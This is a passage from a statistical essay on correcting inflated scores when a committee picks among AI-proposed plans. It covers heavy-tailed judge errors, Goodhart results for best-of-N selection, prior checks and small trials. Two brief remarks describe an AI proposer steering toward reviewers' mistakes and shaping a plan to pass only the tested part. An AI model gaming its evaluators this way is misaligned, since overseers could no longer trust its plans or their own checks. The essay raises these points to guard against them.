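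Fat tails also change how a company should look for ideas. When most gains come from rare large successes, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) recommends a "lean" strategy of trying many ideas in small experiments. A small experiment is enough to detect a huge effect. For AI plans, the equivalent would be to score thousands of plans quickly instead of studying a few dozen carefully.

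### Why a judge's error is different

This advice depends on the error being normal. Azevedo and colleagues justify that assumption from the design of the experiments. The company assigns users at random, and each measured effect is a difference between averages over millions of users. By the central limit theorem, the error in such a difference is nearly normal, and the company can calculate its standard deviation. An error of seven standard deviations then practically never happens, so a result that far out must be mostly real.

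Even an experiment can be wrong because of a bug, and its calculated standard error doesn't include that possibility. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to lower the outcome by 15%. The staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician, who discovered that a bug had unbalanced the two groups. An analyst who trusted the standard error and used a fat-tailed prior would have taken a sufficiently extreme result at face value.

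Kohavi and colleagues also tried to replicate a published 55% increase in clicks from rounded corners, based on 919 visits. Their three experiments, each with about two million users or more, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. A fat-tailed prior would have shrunk the original 55% heavily toward zero, because that result was only about two standard errors from zero. The prior that works for Bing therefore protects against errors from small samples, but it doesn't protect against broken measurements.

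The error in a judge's score for an unprecedented plan may come from a single false belief, and no theorem limits its size. An extreme score is therefore weaker evidence than an equally extreme result from an experiment that averages over millions of independent observations.

The true values of AI plans may well have heavy tails too, since a search through thousands of ideas occasionally finds one far better than the rest. How much to shrink an extreme estimate depends on whether this tail is heavier than the tail of the estimation errors.

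### When higher scores stop helping

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how bad selection can get when the errors have the heavier tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the paper is about training language models, but one theorem applies directly to picking plans by score. It assumes that each score is the plan's true value plus an error independent of that value, and that three conditions hold:

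- True values have a finite mean.
- Errors are subexponential. This means that when the sum of two errors is huge, the reason is almost always that one of them is huge.
- The tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter. For some p above 1, t^p times the probability of a true value above t, divided by the probability of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of plans that score above a threshold t approaches the average of all plans as t rises. Plans chosen with a very high threshold are therefore, on average, little better than plans picked at random.

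To score 1,000, a plan worth 0 needs an error of 1,000 and a plan worth 2 needs an error of 998. Under a Cauchy distribution, these errors are almost equally likely, so the score hardly helps to tell the plans apart. Under a normal distribution with σ = 1, the smaller error is e¹⁹⁹⁸ times as likely, so the score strongly favors the better plan. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value of plans scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, if the error's tail falls as fast as a normal distribution's, the error is independent of the true value, and true values have no upper limit.

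The next table applies this to batches in which the committee picks the plan with the highest raw score. True values are normal with τ = 1, and the error has a scale of 1.

| Plans compared | Value of the choice, normal error | Value of the choice, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | Below 0.001 |

With Cauchy errors, the committee does best with about six plans. If it has 100 and knows the error distribution, it can instead choose the plan with the highest corrected estimate. That plan would have a score near 2.5 and yield about 0.75 on average. With heavy-tailed errors, the correction therefore improves the choice as well as the forecast.

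*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for systems that use a reward model to pick the best of N answers. It assumes that true values are bounded and independent of the errors. If the errors are normal, the chosen answer keeps getting better as N grows. If their tails fall exponentially, it stops improving but stays better than average, and if the tails are heavier, that advantage eventually disappears. A stronger correlation between scores and true values doesn't change which of these happens, but it can delay the decline until N is larger.

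*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion for a class of distributions whose tails fall roughly like exp(−x^θ), where θ can be less than 1. It shows that the reward of the best of n answers grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), so picking the best answer doesn't lead to the most severe failures. This bound limits the winner's score, but if the errors have such tails with θ below 1 and the true values have lighter ones, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies, and the chosen plan's true value still returns to the average.

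#### How heavy are the tails in practice?

The evidence from reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by another language model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found no extreme ones. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but don't prove them.

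Gui and colleagues compared scores with true outcomes for 13 reward models on five kinds of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. When programs were chosen by their score from the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32.

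But we can't tell from 32 answers per question what would happen with thousands. Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until N is around 1/δ. A committee that has only tested batches of 100 therefore knows very little about which kind of plan would win among 10,000. Plans are also harder to judge than short answers, and nobody seems to have measured the tail of the errors made in judging them.

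### When the error depends on the plan

Most of the results so far assume that the size of the error is independent of the plan's true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes the same assumption and compares power-law tails, in which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x. If the true values have the heavier tail, high scores remain an excellent guide to true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail, scores and true values become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring plans.

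This negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the larger the error a plan needs to pass a threshold, the more its actual error tends to exceed that minimum. A bad plan needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to overshoot by more and end up with the higher score. For power-law errors and evenly spread true values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If scores and true values have a correlation of 0.9, choosing more strictly than the top 49% may backfire. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

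When errors depend on true values, even normal errors can make selection useless. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all other plans without error. The errors average zero at every true value. But a score of 6 almost always belongs to an ordinary plan with a large error, because plans worth 6 are far rarer. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans approaches zero.

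Selecting plans by score gives worse results if the evaluator is least reliable about bad plans. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their variance is largest at a below-average true value, picking the highest-scoring plan from ever larger batches eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where selection became harmful, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors have the same mean and variance for every plan, but their tails get heavier as plans get worse. Stricter selection then drives the average true value of the selected plans toward minus infinity.

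*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in which errors and true values are related. In the first, they are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors, so selecting higher scores raises the true value without limit. In the second, true values can't fall below zero, errors are heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mostly with plans worth close to zero. Selecting higher scores then drives the average true value down to zero, the lowest possible value. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error then implies an even worse plan.

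These constructed examples show that an analyst can't rely on the average error, its variance or an overall correlation to decide whether very high scores are safe to follow. They aren't evidence that AI plans behave like the examples. Such a link could plausibly arise because ambitious plans are both harder to judge and more likely to fail badly, or because the proposer steers toward the reviewers' mistakes.

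### Plans that could be disasters

A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 implies that no plan is worth −100. This is too optimistic for an engineered fungus that might destroy crops. The analyst can instead use a mixture prior, in which 98% of plans come from the usual normal distribution and 2% are disasters worth −100.

If reviewers recognize every disaster, disasters would score around −100, so the mixture changes nothing for a plan that scored 3.55. The mixture's effect therefore depends on how many disasters the reviewers miss. Suppose missed disasters get the same scores as ordinary plans.

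| Disasters that reviewers miss | Chance that a plan scoring 3.55 is a disaster | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.77 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.57 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| All | 2.0% | −0.26 |

If reviewers miss every disaster, doing nothing is better than carrying out the best of 100 plans, even though that plan is 98% likely to be an ordinary one worth 1.77 on average.

Missed disasters may also score higher than ordinary plans, because a plan can look better when it ignores a danger. Suppose reviewers miss only 10% of disasters, but the ones they miss score 2 points higher on average than ordinary plans. Each extra point then multiplies the odds of a hidden disaster by about 2.7. The corrected estimate peaks at 0.44 for a score of 2 and is negative above a score of about 3. The usual winner at 3.55 has a 2.5% chance of being a disaster and a corrected estimate of −0.82. The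 typical best of 10,000 plans, with a score of 5.45, has a 15% chance and an estimate of −12.6.

Errors can have a heavy tail even when the scores don't. On a scale from 1 to 10, no rating is extreme, but a reviewer who gives an ordinary rating to a catastrophic plan has made an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if a measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of its error is essentially the lower tail of the true values. So even when no ratings look extreme, an analyst should ask how bad the worst plans could be.

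### Why a small sample reveals so little

Only the few cases in a tail provide information about its shape, whereas all the data help estimate the mean and spread. Suppose true values follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled so that the middle half of plans covers the same range as under the usual normal prior. A pilot of 20 plans then has a 42% chance of containing no value beyond ±3, in which case it would look much like a normal sample. But with normally distributed error, the normal prior shrinks a score of 10 to 5, while the Student-t prior shrinks it only to about 9.6.

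The share of plans that end in disaster is even harder to estimate from pilots. If none of 20 pilot plans is a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the true share is still 14%. If a disaster is worth −100, this makes the average value of a plan uncertain by up to 14 points. More pilots lower the bound slowly, and it is still 1% after 300 plans without a disaster. For severe harm, the analyst has to rely mostly on knowledge of what the plan could do and on how often similar technologies have gone badly wrong.

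We can't tell from scores alone whether the plans' true values or the scoring errors have the heavy tail. In the opening example, a Cauchy prior with a normal error produces the same distribution of scores as a normal prior with a Cauchy error, because in both cases the score is the sum of one normal and one Cauchy number. Collecting more scores therefore wouldn't help us choose between the models, even though a score of 10 becomes 9.8 under the Cauchy prior and 0.2 under the normal prior. The empirical Bayes methods described earlier avoid this ambiguity only by assuming that the error distribution is known.

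If either the prior or the error had Cauchy tails, the highest of 100 scores would typically be above 40. A top score of 3.55 in a batch of 100 is therefore strong evidence that neither does, as long as the rating scale allowed higher scores.

### Which tails to use

Besides the normal and Cauchy distributions, the analyst can use the double exponential, whose tails fall exponentially. With a double-exponential prior and a normal error, both with a standard deviation of 1, the correction subtracts at most 1.41, however high the score. If the prior is normal and the error is double-exponential, with the same standard deviations, the corrected estimate never exceeds 1.41.

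| Prior | Error | Estimate for 3.55 | Estimate for 10 | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1.77 | 5.00 | The scores look normal up to the highest one, and large hidden errors are unlikely |
| Double exponential | Normal | 2.16 | 8.59 | Someone has measured the plan's effect, and exceptional plans are plausible |
| Cauchy | Normal | 2.91 | 9.80 | As above, with good evidence that a few plans are far better than the rest |
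| Normal | Double exponential | 1.39 | 1.41 | The score is a judgment, and plans can't be much better than usual |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.64 | 0.20 | As above, and judges sometimes make enormous mistakes |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 1.77 | 5.00 | Both a breakthrough and an enormous mistake are plausible |

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) argues for heavy-tailed priors with a famous baseball example. Early in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had a batting average of 0.400, while the average of 18 players was 0.265. Ordinary shrinkage predicted 0.290 for the rest of his season, but he hit 0.346. Heavy-tailed priors shrank his average less and also reduced the total squared error over all 18 players. But the players with the next three highest early averages fell from 0.378, 0.356 and 0.333 to 0.298, 0.276 and 0.222. Taking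 every high average at face value would have been a bad policy even in baseball, where most of the error comes from chance in a known number of at-bats.

*A case for robust Bayesian priors with applications to clinical trials* (Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi) recommends heavy-tailed priors because the analysis then discards the prior when it conflicts with the data. This is an advantage when the data come from a large trial, but not when the only data are a reviewer's opinion of a written plan, because the prior is then more reliable than the data.

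For plans that exist only on paper, the error should therefore have a tail at least as heavy as the prior's. However, a normal prior can make the analyst almost impossible to convince. With a normal prior and Cauchy errors, a second independent judge who also gives the plan a 10 raises the estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.4. It would take about a dozen such judges to make a true value near 10 plausible. Such resistance may be reasonable if there is a known limit on what the plan can achieve, but not if breakthroughs are possible.

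When both the prior and the error have heavy tails, a second score can change the estimate a lot. After one score of 10, the double-Cauchy model gives 5. If a second judge with an independent error also gives the plan a 10, the estimate rises to 9.6, and if the second judge gives it a 0, the estimate falls to 0.4. The normal model's estimate would move only to 6.7 or 3.3. A second AI model may not have an independent error, so a small trial of the plan is better where one is possible. A trial's result comes from many observations, so its error is likely to be closer to normal, which gives the analyst more reason to believe an extreme value. A small trial may still miss a rare disaster, so the mixture prior is still necessary for any plan that could do serious harm.

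## Checking a prior and deciding when none can be trusted

After settling on a prior and an error model, an analyst can test them together against the scores before the committee chooses a plan, and against outcomes afterward. Both tests have gaps, and for some plans the second test never happens. The committee may then have to decide without a prior it trusts.

### Comparing the scores with the prediction

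A prior and an error model together predict how the scores in a batch should be distributed. In the running example, scores should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The table shows the range in which each of three features of a 100-plan batch should fall 95% of the time.

| Feature of the 100 scores | Predicted range | Possible causes of a value outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.28 to 0.28 | Wrong prior mean, or a shared bias |
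| Variance | 1.5 to 2.6 | Wrong τ or wrong σ |
| Highest score | 2.5 to 4.9 | Wrong tails, or wrong τ or σ |

If the scores have a variance of 2, 100 of them are enough for this check to rule out both wrong spreads from the earlier examples. With σ = 1, a τ of 2 predicts a variance of 5 and a τ of 0.5 predicts 1.25. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) uses the highest observed average as the test when the concern is the upper tail of the true effects.

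The statistician George Box proposed the basic version of this check in 1980. For a single score, it divides the distance from the prior mean by √(τ² + σ²). Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, apply it to seven trials of steroids for hospitalized COVID-19 patients, using the other six as the prior for each. The large RECOVERY trial was 1.24 standard deviations from the prediction based on the other six, which is unremarkable.

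The single-score version can mislead when applied to a winner. A score of 3.55 is 2.5 standard deviations from the prior mean. A randomly chosen plan would score that far from the mean only about 1% of the time, but 3.55 is the average score for the best of 100 plans. The analyst should therefore compare the winner's score with the predicted highest score.

#### Faults that the scores cannot reveal

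Passing the check doesn't establish the shrinkage weight, because the scores give only the sum τ² + σ², not τ² and σ² separately. The check can also miss a shared bias. If the reviewers score every plan 1 point too high and the assumed prior mean is also 1 point too high, the average score matches the prediction.

Bayarri and Castellanos make the general point that such a check cannot tell a bad prior from a bad error model. *Comment* (2008), a published reply to their paper, recommends checking the error model first, because a conflict between prior and data is meaningful only if the error model holds. For plans, the work with second judges and measured outcomes therefore has to come before any test of the prior.

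Checks for prior-data conflict can also miss a prior that is too wide. In one standard model for counts, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) finds that a uniform prior gets a perfect result on the check whatever the data. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis. With τ = 10, no plausible score for a single plan would look surprising. The variance of the whole batch would reveal the problem, because it would be 2 instead of the predicted 101, but only if the analyst also treats too little spread as a failure.

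Checking a prior against the scores used to estimate it hardly tests it, because the mean and variance match by construction. Bayarri and Castellanos show that this double use of the data can let clearly wrong models pass. They prefer to remove the information in the highest score before fitting the model, then check whether that score is surprising under the fitted model.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes one option after a failed check, which is to list fallback priors in order before seeing the data, then move down the list until the conflict disappears. That's sensible in many fields, but if the fallbacks get wider, each step weakens the correction. Suppose the scores have a variance of 3 instead of 2, and the winner scores 4.34. Its estimated value is 2.90 if the plans differ more than expected (τ² = 2), but 1.45 if the reviewers are less accurate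 than expected (σ² = 2). The analyst should find out which is true before widening the prior.

### Keeping a record of outcomes

Outcomes can show whether the corrected estimates are right on average. The committee writes down each corrected estimate before carrying out the plan. Once the result is in, the analyst computes

z = (outcome − corrected estimate) / √(wσ² + variance of the outcome measurement).

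The denominator is the predicted standard deviation, which is 0.71 in the running example if the committee measures outcomes exactly. If the model is correct, z averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, even though every plan in the record is a winner.

The average of n independent values of z has a standard error of 1/√n. With 20 outcomes, an average shortfall has to reach about 0.45 units, or 0.32 points of value in the running example, to be two standard errors from zero. For a shortfall of 0.1 units to be that far from zero, the committee needs about 400 outcomes. In both cases, a true shortfall of exactly that size would produce an average beyond two standard errors only half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, the committee needs about 40 outcomes if it is 0.45 units and about 800 if it is 0.1 units. Big mistakes can be detected with far fewer outcomes, as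 in the earlier example of the committee that assumed a τ of 2 instead of 1.

If the standard deviation of the z values is well above 1, the committee's estimates are less precise than it believes, perhaps because σ is too small or the errors have heavy tails. With 20 outcomes, this standard deviation has a standard error of about 16%. Listing the z values by score and by novelty also helps, because a shortfall confined to the most novel plans suggests that they need their own σ.

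All of this requires independent outcomes. If the z values have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because one AI system wrote all the plans, 20 outcomes give as much information about the average as four independent ones, and 400 give as much as five. The committee then needs records from different systems and periods, which take longer to collect.

For many important plans, the record will never exist. A committee that starts four plans a year, each taking five years, has to wait about ten years for 20 outcomes, and by then its plans come from different AI systems. Those 20 outcomes would also provide as little evidence about rare disasters as a pilot of 20 plans does. A plan such as releasing an engineered fungus happens once, and its outcome comes too late to help with that decision, so any evidence about the prior has to come from other plans.

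### Scoring the winner again on fresh data

Evaluating the chosen plan again is much quicker than waiting for its outcome. Hu and Tang tested this kind of re-evaluation in the loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. They scored the first and current instructions on items the loop had never used for selection, then compared the estimated gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table covers 151 runs that used 16 items for selection, and gives errors in percentage points.

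| Source of the estimated gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same scores after shrinkage | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit took a tenth of the loop's budget of 1,280 evaluations and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit is also less useful when the selection used plenty of data. In runs with 256 selection items, the loop's own report was off by 4.7 points, while a 64-item audit was off by 6.7.

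The fresh items should be additional to the selection data rather than split off from it. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a rewrite on one half of the selection items and adopting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items in total, those runs ended 1.6 points below runs that kept the apparent best, although the difference could be chance.

#### Correcting benchmark results after a search

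*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for when a search has left a shortlist of candidates. SIREN freezes the shortlist and makes ten random splits of a separate pool of test questions. In each split, it uses one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other half to score the weighted mixture. It then averages the scores over the splits and estimates the uncertainty of that average with a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the questions.

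The tests used math and law questions, 11 open-weight models and two search methods. The top score in the pool exceeded the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. Using the top score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning beat the default setup in 67 of 176 comparisons, against 9 with SIREN.

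These figures favor SIREN because the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting. That weighting gives a candidate with five points higher accuracy only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and the best candidate may be better than that. A simpler method also removes the luck, by repeatedly picking the best candidate on one half and scoring it on the other. The top score exceeded this method's estimate by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. The guarantees for SIREN's intervals cover only the frozen shortlist, not what a new search would find.

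#### What a fresh score leaves uncorrected

A fresh evaluation removes luck in the selection, because its errors didn't help the plan win, but it doesn't remove errors common to both evaluations. Hu and Tang's fresh items test the same skill with the same kind of answer key, but a judge who rereads a plan brings the same misunderstandings to it. If half of the error variance in the running example is stable across readings, a second reading of the winner averages 2.66, halfway between the original 3.55 and the true 1.77. A second judge with independent errors would average 1.77, but any bias that both judges share would remain in full.

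A fresh score is an unbiased measurement, but a committee that switches plans whenever that score passes a threshold still needs a prior. The rule selects again for scores that are high by luck. Suppose the committee replaces its current program, worth 2.5, whenever an independent second score for the winner exceeds 2.5. This happens in about 28% of batches, and the plans the committee adopts are worth 2.33 on average, less than the program they replace.

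### Working backward from the decision

When nobody can agree on a prior, the analyst can calculate which priors would lead to choosing the plan and ask whether any of them is credible. I. J. Good proposed this reversal in 1950, using extrasensory perception as his example. If someone correctly guesses 20 random digits in a row, that result is 10²⁰ times as likely under perfect clairvoyance as under chance. Anyone who still doubts clairvoyance must have started with odds below one in 10²⁰, and the analyst can ask them to defend those odds.

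For a plan with score V and an alternative worth c, where c is below V and above the prior mean m, the plan wins in the normal model if

τ²/σ² > (c − m)/(V − c).

The table applies this to the winner at 3.55 and the current program at 2.5, with σ = 1.

| Prior mean | Smallest τ at which the plan wins | Share of all plans that would then beat the program |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.83 | 3% |
| 0 | 1.54 | 5% |
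| 1 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 23% |

The last column is the easiest to discuss, because a committee may well have an opinion about whether a typical batch of 100 plans contains five that beat its current program. Few people have an opinion about τ.

The scores narrow the range further. If their variance is 2 and the prior mean is 0, the plan wins only when w is above 0.70, which requires σ to be below 0.77. The disagreement about the prior is now a question about the reviewers' accuracy, which the committee can investigate.

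Held and colleagues describe a related calculation for doubters. They find the widest skeptical prior, centered on zero, that still lets the 95% posterior interval include zero. For a score of 3.55 with σ = 1, that prior puts 95% of plans between −1.3 and 1.3. Someone who thinks plans vary more than that should accept that this one probably beats doing nothing.

The arithmetic is easy, but critics object that the method lets people cheat by picking the prior that gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that working backward to a prior doesn't make this inevitable. The committee can protect itself by writing down which priors it finds credible before it sees where the threshold falls. If the threshold lies in the middle of the credible range, though, the method shows only that the decision is close.

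### Judging by the worst prior in a set

A committee can also keep every prior it considers reasonable, compute the corrected estimate under each, and judge the plan by the lowest. Suppose it allows prior means from −1 to 1 and values of τ from 0.5 to 2. With σ = 1, the corrected estimate for the winning plan, which scored 3.55, ranges from −0.09 to 3.04. Because the lowest estimate is negative, the committee would choose doing nothing over the plan. To beat a program worth 2.5 under this rule, a plan would need a score above 16.5.

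The main objection to worst-case rules is that, with a wide enough set of priors, they reject every novel plan, and whoever adds the most pessimistic prior makes the decision. These rules also treat the current program as safe, though its future value may be uncertain too.

The set becomes more useful after the analyst removes the priors that fail the predictive check. If the 100 scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the reviewers are known to have σ = 1 and no shared bias, only priors with τ from about 0.74 to 1.30 and a mean within about 0.28 of zero pass. Under these priors, the winner is worth between 1.06 and 2.34. The current program is the better choice under all of them, so the committee doesn't have to choose a prior. But if σ could be as low as 0.5, the winner could be worth more than 3, and the priors again lead to different decisions.

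Checking a whole set of priors can be harder than checking a single prior. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that existing checks had not been extended to density ratio classes, which are sets of priors whose densities lie between two bounding curves.

A committee willing to give each prior a probability can average over the priors instead of using the worst-case one. This amounts to using a hierarchical prior, and the committee's dispute is then about the probabilities.

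### Info-gap analysis

Ben-Haim, who asked where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, proposes a method that doesn't use any. The committee first sets a minimum acceptable value, G. The analyst gives each score V an error scale s, and computes the plan's robustness:

robustness = (V − G)/s, or zero if this is negative.

This is how many error scales too high the score could be before the plan falls short of G. The committee picks the most robust plan.

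In the earlier example, a familiar plan scores 3 with an error scale of 1, and a novel plan scores 6 with an error scale of 3. If the committee needs a value of at least 1, the familiar plan has the higher robustness, 2 against 1.67. If it needs at least 2, the novel plan does, 1.33 against 1. The choice changes when the required value G is 1.5, whereas in the Bayesian analysis it changed when τ was about 2.65. This approach is appealing because a committee is more likely to know what value it needs than how much the plans vary.

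Ben-Haim argues that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. This holds, for example, if every plan's error divided by its scale follows the same distribution around the score. Even then, robustness would only rank the plans and wouldn't give any plan's probability of success.

The weakness is that robustness starts from the raw score, which overstates the winning plan's value. The best of 100 plans, with a score of 3.55, has a robustness of 1.05 against a program worth 2.5. Treating the error around the score as normal would give the plan an 85% chance of beating the program, but with the correct prior the chance is 15%. When all the plans have the same s, the method also always picks the one with the highest score.

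The calculation is quick, but the committee still has to decide how much robustness is enough. If it requires a robustness of 2, a novel plan with an error scale s of 3 must score 8.5 to replace the program. A poorly understood plan gets a large s, so a strict requirement can again exclude every new plan.

### Intervals for a winner without a prior

Another approach treats the scores as unbiased measurements and corrects only for selection. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) points out that the usual 95% interval, V ± 1.96σ, fails for a winner. For the best of the 100 plans in the running example, the interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

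Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive intervals that work for any true values. In the simplest case, with independent errors, they use the fact that the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up. Given the runner-up's score R, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below R. The analyst then looks for the true value μ at which the observed score is exactly the median of that distribution:

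1 − Φ((V − μ)/σ) = ½ [1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)].

This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval.

If the winner scores 3.55 and the runner-up scores 1, the estimate is 3.54, almost no correction. In a batch of 100, the runner-up typically scores about 3.04. The estimate then falls to 2.5, with an interval from −3.8 to 5.4, so the results don't help in deciding whether to replace a program worth 2.5.

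A simpler method, called projection, makes the interval wide enough to cover all 100 plans at once, which gives 0.1 to 7.0. Andrews and colleagues also combine the two methods into a hybrid. The hybrid interval has a maximum length, and in simulations based on their applications it was usually shorter than the intervals from either method.

"Inference on Winners" reanalyzed an experiment on matching donations to charity, and its corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the bottom of the conventional interval. In simulations based on the neighborhood data discussed earlier, ordinary empirical Bayes shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't eliminate it, because true effects didn't follow the assumed normal prior, a problem that a method without a prior avoids.

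More recent methods relax some of the requirements. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) needs only a known limit on how often errors of each size occur. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection and gets shorter intervals than existing methods, while choosing almost as well. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) calculates the bias with a formula, but it needs repeated data from the same process and a known cost function, which a one-off plan doesn't have.

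These methods need no prior, but they require strong knowledge of the errors. If every score is 1 too high, the whole interval is also 1 too high. The conditional method also needs the losing scores, so it can't be used when a system submits only its best draft.

A rule can also be too cautious. Suppose the committee switches only if the bottom of the projection interval is above 2.5. A plan then needs a score of about 6, which happens in roughly one batch in 800. That is fairly close to the correct threshold of 5 in the running example, but the rule would still require a 6 if τ were 3, when a score of 2.8 would be enough. Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid intervals were too conservative in their simulations, and warn that such intervals can lead managers to reject a beneficial change. No correction was best on all seven of their criteria. The raw score had the least bias when the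 treatments differed a lot, and choosing and estimating on separate parts of the data had the least when the treatments were similar.

If outcomes keep falling short of even the corrected estimates, selection can't be the whole explanation, and the committee should look for biased scores.

### Carrying out a small part first

A committee that trusts none of its priors can sometimes get a measurement by carrying out a small, reversible part of the plan. Before it starts, it writes down what it will measure and which result would make it stop.

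Such a trial is most valuable when the prior is in dispute. Suppose the committee is certain that τ = 1, and the alternative to the winning plan, which scored 3.55, is its current program, worth 2.5. A trial that revealed the plan's exact value would then be worth only about 0.06, because the plan is unlikely to be better than the program. Now suppose that, after seeing the scores, the committee considers τ = 1 and τ = 2 equally likely. The plan's expected value is 2.3, so without a trial the committee would keep its program. A perfect trial is now worth about 0.30, because there is a good chance that the plan is better. The committee should run the trial if the losses from its expense and delay total less than that.

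A real trial is worth less, because the small version may not predict the full one. A tutoring program can work in three schools with enthusiastic teachers and fail in 300. Some benefits appear only at full scale, and some harms take years to appear. An AI system that aims for approval could also design a plan to do well in the part that people will test. If the committee tries ten plans and picks the one with the best result, the optimizer's curse applies to the trial results.

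The first step must also be reversible. A test with caged mosquitoes meets this requirement, but releasing a fungus on one island doesn't, because the fungus can spread. For some plans, the committee can't learn much about the whole plan from any reversible step. Requiring a successful trial would mean rejecting those plans however good they are, and the committee should make that choice openly.

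### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The class of plans behind the prior, and evidence that the analyst chose it before seeing the scores.
- The source of m, τ, σ and any correction for shared bias, with the number of outcomes behind each.
- All the scores in the batch, and the number of drafts or resubmissions behind the submitted plans.
- The predicted ranges for the average, variance and highest score, next to the observed values.
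- The winner's raw score, its corrected estimate, and the smallest τ and largest σ at which it still beats the alternative.
- A fresh evaluation of the winner, with a reason to believe that its errors differ from those of the first.
- The record of earlier outcomes minus corrected estimates, including abandoned plans.
- The worst result that the reviewers could have missed, the steps that nobody can undo, and the result of a small trial or the reason there wasn't one.
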